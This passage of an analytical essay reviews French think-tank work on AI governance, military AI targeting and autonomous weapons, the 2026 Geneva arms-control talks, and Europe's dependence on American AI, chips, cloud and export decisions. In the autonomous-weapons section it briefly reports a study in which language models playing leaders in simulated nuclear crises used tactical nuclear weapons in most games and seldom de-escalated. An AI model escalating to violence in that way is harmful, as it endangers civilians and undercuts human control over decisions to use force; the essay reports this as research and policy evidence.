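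The AI accidents of summer 2026 then brought the subject to the Security Council, the one UN body whose decisions can bind every member state. France, which held the presidency, called a meeting for 23 September. Altman attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot (2026), writes that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident. He calls the meeting the first stage of a regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible".

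That may be optimistic, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council decision. But the meeting brought the companies' leaders before governments to discuss specific accidents, and de Roucy-Rochegonde had argued that international governance would fail without the people who build the technology.

### AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Most of these efforts, including the AI Act and the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI, do not cover military uses. In *From Ukraine to Gaza* (2024), de Roucy-Rochegonde and Amélie Férey, another Ifri researcher, examined how armies were using AI in the two wars. Her 2025 study lists ten areas in which the Ukrainian army used it, according to a Ukrainian weekly. Autonomous weapons are only one of these areas, and the others include supply, training, military medicine, electronic warfare and target identification.

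She returned to the subject in September 2026 with *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* She writes that Ukraine uses AI to make up for having fewer soldiers and weapons than Russia, while in the Middle East the stronger side uses it to produce targets faster.

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition excludes remotely piloted drones and programs that suggest targets to an officer, such as Lavender, an Israeli program for choosing targets in Gaza. Lavender's operators had only a few dozen seconds to approve each target, according to press investigations that de Roucy-Rochegonde cites. She sees this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it.

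Her most recent example is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026. The attackers hit more than 900 targets in twelve hours with the help of Maven Smart System, an AI targeting program. On the first day they also bombed a primary school in Minab, killing 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged.

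It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this. In 1999, long before such programs, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a targeting error that involved outdated maps. Old data can mislead people without AI, but at a rate of more than one target a minute, they are less likely to notice the mistake.

Evidence of fully autonomous killing is rarer. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy revealed that autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. In April, Volodymyr Zelensky had announced that his army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. This showed that an assault could succeed without soldiers present, but people may well have steered the machines remotely.

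### Whether AI changes the nature of war

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that the nature of war, violence between opposing wills for a political purpose, never changed. Only its character, the forms it takes in a given period, could change. De Roucy-Rochegonde first sets out the case that AI changes only the character. The front in Ukraine, with its trenches and artillery, would not surprise a soldier from 1916. Earlier predictions that machine guns would make attack impossible and that nuclear weapons would make war obsolete were wrong. Politicians also still decide whether to use force.

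She then argues that AI changes war's nature because it changes the people who fight. An officer who has seconds to approve a target, and cannot see why the program chose it, exercises little judgement. Skills that a machine takes over tend to weaken, and studies of heavy GPS users suggest this happens to spatial memory. When a strike goes wrong, it can be unclear whether the operator, the engineer or whoever supplied the data is responsible. A soldier who sends a robot risks nothing, although the shared risk of death was part of what justified killing in war.

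Not all of this is specific to AI. Artillery crews and drone pilots were already killing from relative safety, as she acknowledges in describing the long history of fighting at a distance. The loss of judgement is a newer problem, and her examples support it better. Someone who believes in continuity could accept all of this and still reply that governments chose to attack Iran for political reasons. Her conclusion depends on looking for the human will in both the operator who approves a strike and the government that starts a war.

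She also imagines a war between two powers with equally good AI. Each system would react to the other within seconds, and a side that stopped to consult a human would fall behind. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other and back down. As evidence she cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three advanced language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18 percent of the time. The results are a good argument against letting models act as national leaders, but they are weaker evidence about how real crises would go, because a model playing a leader in a text exercise is quite different from the systems armies use.

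### The Geneva conference

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. Campaigners began pressing for a ban in 2012, and the members set up a group of government experts in 2016. In December 2021 a review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Bannenberg (2022) asked in *Encadrement des robots tueurs* whether states should negotiate outside the convention.

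The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026. In its editorial *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), Ifri called it a moment of truth for the convention and considered France's room for manoeuvre. According to a report from the EGE, a Paris school that teaches economic warfare, France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones under effective human control and strict conditions. France may soon have to explain where it draws that line, because its army plans to have its first robotic combat unit in summer 2027, with about 15 ground robots and 60 drones that de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as capable of fully autonomous missions.

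Some supporters of a treaty want less than a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) wants binding rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, and argues that clear rules would also spare manufacturers expensive redesigns. About 130 countries have supported some kind of agreement, according to *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Russia, the United States and Israel are not among them.

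The United States argues that a binding treaty would give an advantage to adversaries who ignored it, as the technology site Developpez.com reported in *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026). Opponents of new rules also argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, since it requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm.

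The worry about cheating is reasonable. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone may wait for an operator's command or attack on its own, depending on software that its owner can change quickly. Armed groups outside any treaty also use drones. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that 469 of them did so in attacks in 2025, while only ten had access to armed drones in 2010. But cheating is a risk in every arms treaty, and states have banned chemical weapons anyway. A narrow treaty like the one the Red Cross wants would also restrict a law-abiding army less than a complete ban would.

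Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold describes how the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions depends partly on what delegates told him.

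ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

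Even a binding protocol might not have covered programs like Lavender and Maven, because an officer formally approves the targets. If de Roucy-Rochegonde is right about automation bias, a rule requiring human approval would change little unless it also gave the officer enough time and information to reject a target.

Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. States used separate negotiations to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack, an example of the American argument about adversaries. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for the countries that joined, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out of it too.

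## Europe's dependence on American AI

The American refusal to accept binding rules matters more in Europe because European companies and armies rely heavily on American technology. Several of the centre's authors have asked how Europe could reduce that reliance, or at least profit from it. Benjamin Pajot saw an opportunity in early 2025, when a Chinese start-up with 143 employees released a model that competed with the best American ones and let anyone download it.

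### DeepSeek and open innovation

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Investors feared that China was catching up and that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. The American chip designer Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, about $600 billion. Many commentators spoke of a new "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. In *Un « moment DeepSeek » ?*, a briefing of 26 March, Pajot (2025) rejected the comparison because DeepSeek had optimised existing techniques rather than making a scientific breakthrough.

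DeepSeek saved computing power by dividing its model into "expert" parts and running only those relevant to a request. Pajot also connects R1 with the spread of distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy some of its abilities cheaply. American companies could copy the efficiency gains, and distillation had not yet produced models far better than those already on the market.

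He also doubted DeepSeek's cost figure of $6 million, which left out data centres, salaries and earlier research. He found a specialist firm's estimate of $1.6 billion for the necessary investment more plausible. The first figure covers a training run and the second covers the equipment and organisation behind it, so the second is more relevant to a European government wondering whether it could do the same.

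Pajot still thought that DeepSeek had shown a way forward for Europe. If efficiency mattered as well as computing power, European developers of small, specialised models had a better chance. He recommended open innovation, in which developers publish models and tools for others to build on, and wrote that Europeans, with their long history in open source software, should have been in DeepSeek's position. He saw promise in OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, and in CurrentAI, a foundation created at the Paris summit. Europe would still need data centres, but he wanted its countries to share them, though he admitted that national rivalries made this a distant prospect.

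In benchmark tests, R1 beat other open models and came close to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were then among the most advanced. Pajot was therefore right that open development could compete, but the proof came from a Chinese company. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also claimed to match or beat American models in some areas. Pajot thinks Chinese companies publish models partly to attract talent and win users abroad, especially in emerging countries.

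Pajot did not expect efficient models to end the race for computing power, because a more efficient technology can end up consuming more resources as people use it more, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. This complicates his European strategy, since a laboratory that publishes a more efficient method also helps competitors that have far more chips.

### Using the giants' resources

Twelve days later, Hugo Le Picard gave different advice in *European Startups and Generative AI* (2025), arguing that Europe should use the American companies' resources and make its money from applications. He co-founded Clone, an image-generation start-up, so he knows this dependence from experience and also has a commercial interest in cheap access.

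A French start-up that sells software for summarising medical reports, for example, would deal with American companies at every stage. It could hardly afford to train its own foundation model, since a leading one cost about $100 million in late 2024 and the head of Anthropic expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion within two years. To run a model, it would probably rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together had 68 percent of the world cloud market. Those computers would probably contain chips from Nvidia, which had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors. Its engineers would use free tools such as PyTorch, whose development Meta influences. Its customers would want the product to work with Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, which together had 74 percent of the market for office software. If it made a phone app, it would need Apple's and Google's app stores.

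The cloud companies also give start-ups free credits. Le Picard acknowledges that the credits are meant to create long-term dependence, since moving to another provider is difficult and expensive. But a young company with little money may be unable to start without them.

He considers full independence unfeasible in the short term and not necessarily desirable. In his view, most of the economic value comes from using AI throughout the economy, and a country can benefit greatly without producing the models. A rush to build national models would mainly enrich Nvidia. The American giants are competing so hard that none dares to cut its investment, and this competition lowers prices for European customers.

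Le Picard therefore argues that Europe should specialise in industries it knows well, such as cars, aerospace and biotechnology, and in fields with their own rules. In law, for example, differences between common law and civil law gave French AI companies like Jimini some protection from their American competitor Harvey, which had raised $200 million. He also recommends development tools, such as software for testing models or making them run faster, where technical skill counts for more than money. European companies could develop products at home, where engineers cost less, and sell them in the richer American market.

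The money available supports Le Picard's caution about competing directly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €50 billion of public money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend up to $320 billion in 2025, compared with $230 billion in 2024, so they had evidently not cut back in response to DeepSeek's cheaper methods. Le Picard attributes much of Europe's weakness to causes other than the giants' dominance, including a small venture capital market, few large pension funds and customers divided by language. More public money would not remove these obstacles, so he wants governments to make private investment easier.

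The Dutch nonprofit SOMO found that Mistral, like OpenAI and Anthropic, depends deeply on a few American companies for hardware, infrastructure and platforms, Euronews (2025) reported. It concluded that public support for European start-ups could therefore strengthen the giants it is supposed to challenge. This concern applies to Le Picard's proposal to make Mistral a continental champion. He could reply that Europe still gains if AI makes its hospitals and factories more productive, even when part of the money goes to American suppliers, but this assumes that those suppliers will continue to serve Europe.

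### The June 2026 restrictions

On 12 June 2026 the White House used export restrictions to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restrictions applied to allies as well as rivals, and European companies that had begun to rely on the models lost access overnight. Mathilde Velliet told Bloomberg at the time that the decision "materializes a risk that had been on everyone's mind outside of the US", in comments reproduced on Ifri's *Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence* page. She expected Mistral to gain in the long run, as Europe's only large developer of AI models.

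The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The US Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In November Anthropic released successors to both models and made Fable 5.2 generally available.

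The episode exposes a gap in Le Picard's argument. Competition between American companies protects European customers from high prices, and it would have helped in June, because a company that lost Claude could turn to OpenAI or Google. But it gives no protection if Washington restricts all of them. Le Picard also recommends encryption, so that manufacturers can choose a cloud provider on price and quality while keeping control of their data. Encryption can stop a provider from reading a file, but it does not protect against restrictions either, because the provider can still close the account.

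Pajot's open models are more useful for reducing this dependence than as a plan for European leadership. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has downloaded to its own servers, and a model somewhat weaker than the best is good enough for many tasks. A bank could use a closed model every day and keep an open one ready as a replacement, though it would have to test the replacement. Pajot notes that DeepSeek had not published R1's training data and that the model followed Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. He also reports that DeepSeek's app stored users' data in China, a problem that a company avoids by running the model itself. The company would still need chips, which would probably be American.

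It is harder to tell whether Mistral has gained commercially, but it has at least one important customer in the French defence ministry. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, describes how the ministry uses its partnership with the company to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon.

### How much electricity AI will need

Running AI in Europe takes data centres and a great deal of electricity, whoever owns the models. *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand* (de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard, February 2025) estimates how much electricity AI will use worldwide. According to Ifri's summary, AI accounted for about 10 percent of data centres' electricity demand at the time, and its share would probably reach around 20 percent by 2030.

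Newer projections suggest that this was too low. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Three quarters of the 515 terawatt-hour increase is about 386 terawatt-hours, so AI's share in 2030 would be about 39 percent even if it had used no electricity in 2025. If it already used 10 percent of the 2025 total, as in the Ifri paper, the share would be about 43 percent.

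The two forecasts appear to count different things. The Ifri summary refers to AI workloads, meaning computing tasks, wherever they run. The IEA's figure refers to AI facilities, which may also do other work, while ordinary data centres run some AI. But a 20 percent share of the IEA's total is 200 terawatt-hours, so to reconcile the forecasts, nearly half of the electricity that the new AI facilities use would have to serve something other than AI. This is unlikely in buildings that companies fill with expensive AI chips.

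The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, had already come closer to the IEA in 2025. One of its experts told DirectIndustry (2025) that generative AI alone used 15 percent of data centres' electricity and could reach 35 percent in five years. Although generative AI is only part of all AI, this estimate of its current share is higher than Ifri's for AI as a whole, so the researchers disagreed about current use as well as growth. All of these figures for 2030 are forecasts. The IEA warns that slow grid connections and equipment shortages are holding back construction, and that projects planned in Denmark and Finland, among other places, far exceed what the grids can now support.

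### Defence start-ups and the old arms industry

An interruption of less than three weeks would inconvenience a law firm, but it could be disastrous for an army at war. American DefTech companies, which build military products around software and AI, now offer them to allied armies. *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the DefTech company Anduril, who wants the United States to be "the world gun store".

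DefTech companies develop products with investors' money and expect governments to buy them later, whereas traditional arms manufacturers wait for a government to specify what it wants and sign a contract. Software is central to DefTech products, and updates can improve them after delivery. The war in Ukraine has increased demand for cheap weapons of this kind. Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025 for more than $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each.

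Europe has both large groups and start-ups, but they work together badly. According to Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, the large groups fear that start-ups will take too much of the profit, and they invest in new technology only once a public contract covers the risk. Many start-ups cannot grow without the large groups' factories and access to ministries. Some sell themselves to a large group, as France's Preligens did to Safran in 2024. Europe depends entirely on foreign companies for the digital platforms and infrastructure that connect weapons, sensors and commanders.

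The authors want European governments to organise cooperation between old and new companies. Standard contract clauses would settle who owns an invention, who is liable for a fault and how partners share revenue. Common technical standards would let an army connect one company's drone to another's command software without being tied to either. Governments would pay for prototypes and production capacity before placing an order, share military data for training and testing AI, and concentrate on a few technologies. They would also hold quarterly reviews, quickly stop what does not work, cut procedures and encourage large European companies to invest in start-ups.

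Common standards are probably the most useful of these proposals for reducing dependence, because they make a supplier easier to replace. The early payments need more scrutiny because they move the risk of failure from companies to taxpayers, and the study does not estimate their cost. Papaemmanuel also sits on the board of Defense Angels, a network of investors in defence start-ups, and several of Ifri's donors, including Safran and Helsing, could receive such payments. The study does warn governments against betting on a few "champions". Le Picard's plan for Mistral is such a bet, though in civilian AI.

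Their seven proposals also include little on replacing the American cloud services and platforms whose dominance they describe. Ifri's September 2026 study *Le virage militaire de la tech* returns to that problem. It traces how Silicon Valley, after long keeping its distance from the military in public, has openly gone back to its origins in defence work. Google, Meta, Anthropic, Palantir and Anduril now all have contracts with the Pentagon. The study treats this as a risk to state sovereignty and democratic balance, above all in Europe, which still relies on infrastructure from some of these companies.

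### Who can switch off a wartime service

Ukraine has already experienced this risk. *Silicon Valley and War* (Nocetti, 2026) describes how technology companies became decisive actors in the war, and Nocetti explained the consequences in an interview with Politique étrangère, *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026). Microsoft and SpaceX both took part without being ordered to. From February 2022, Microsoft stopped cyberattacks on Ukrainian networks and helped move government data to its servers elsewhere in Europe. SpaceX provided Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian military communications came to depend on.

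The companies supply infrastructure that the army cannot do without, which gives them something close to a veto. Nocetti does not call this a privatised war, because the companies do not fight. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, has made several decisions on his own since the summer of 2022 that could affect military operations. Nocetti accepts such companies' help when it lets a country under attack defend itself, provided that democratic governments keep control.

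He proposes a new international convention or protocol that would make states responsible for supervising their own technology companies when these provide essential services to a side in a war. The companies would have to assess the risks to civilians beforehand and record every decision to grant or cut off access, possibly with independent audits. Contracts would guarantee continuous service, which a company could not end on its own.

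These rules would deal well with a decision like Musk's, but would do much less about one like the White House's in June 2026, when the government itself cut off access. Making Washington responsible for SpaceX might even increase the US government's power over a European army that uses Starlink. A contract cannot help much either, since an American company has to obey American export controls whatever it has promised its customers. Nocetti regards international cooperation on technological dependence as the most delicate part of his plan.

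In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who wrote *The Brussels Effect*, starts from the June restrictions, which she regards as further proof that the United States is an unreliable ally. Still, like Le Picard, she calls total technological sovereignty an illusion, and she proposes selective sovereignty as a third way between that illusion and submission. Bradford has some connection to Ifri, since she also published *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (2026) in its journal.

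A selective policy requires deciding which dependencies are worth removing. One reasonable test is how much damage a sudden interruption would do before the user found a replacement. A start-up that edits photographs can follow Le Picard's advice and rent whatever is cheapest. A hospital or a bank could do the same if it kept an open-weight model in reserve. An army needs more than a reserve model for its communications and command software, because it may have no time to switch during an attack. France's partnership with Mistral meets part of that need, but Mistral still depends on American hardware.
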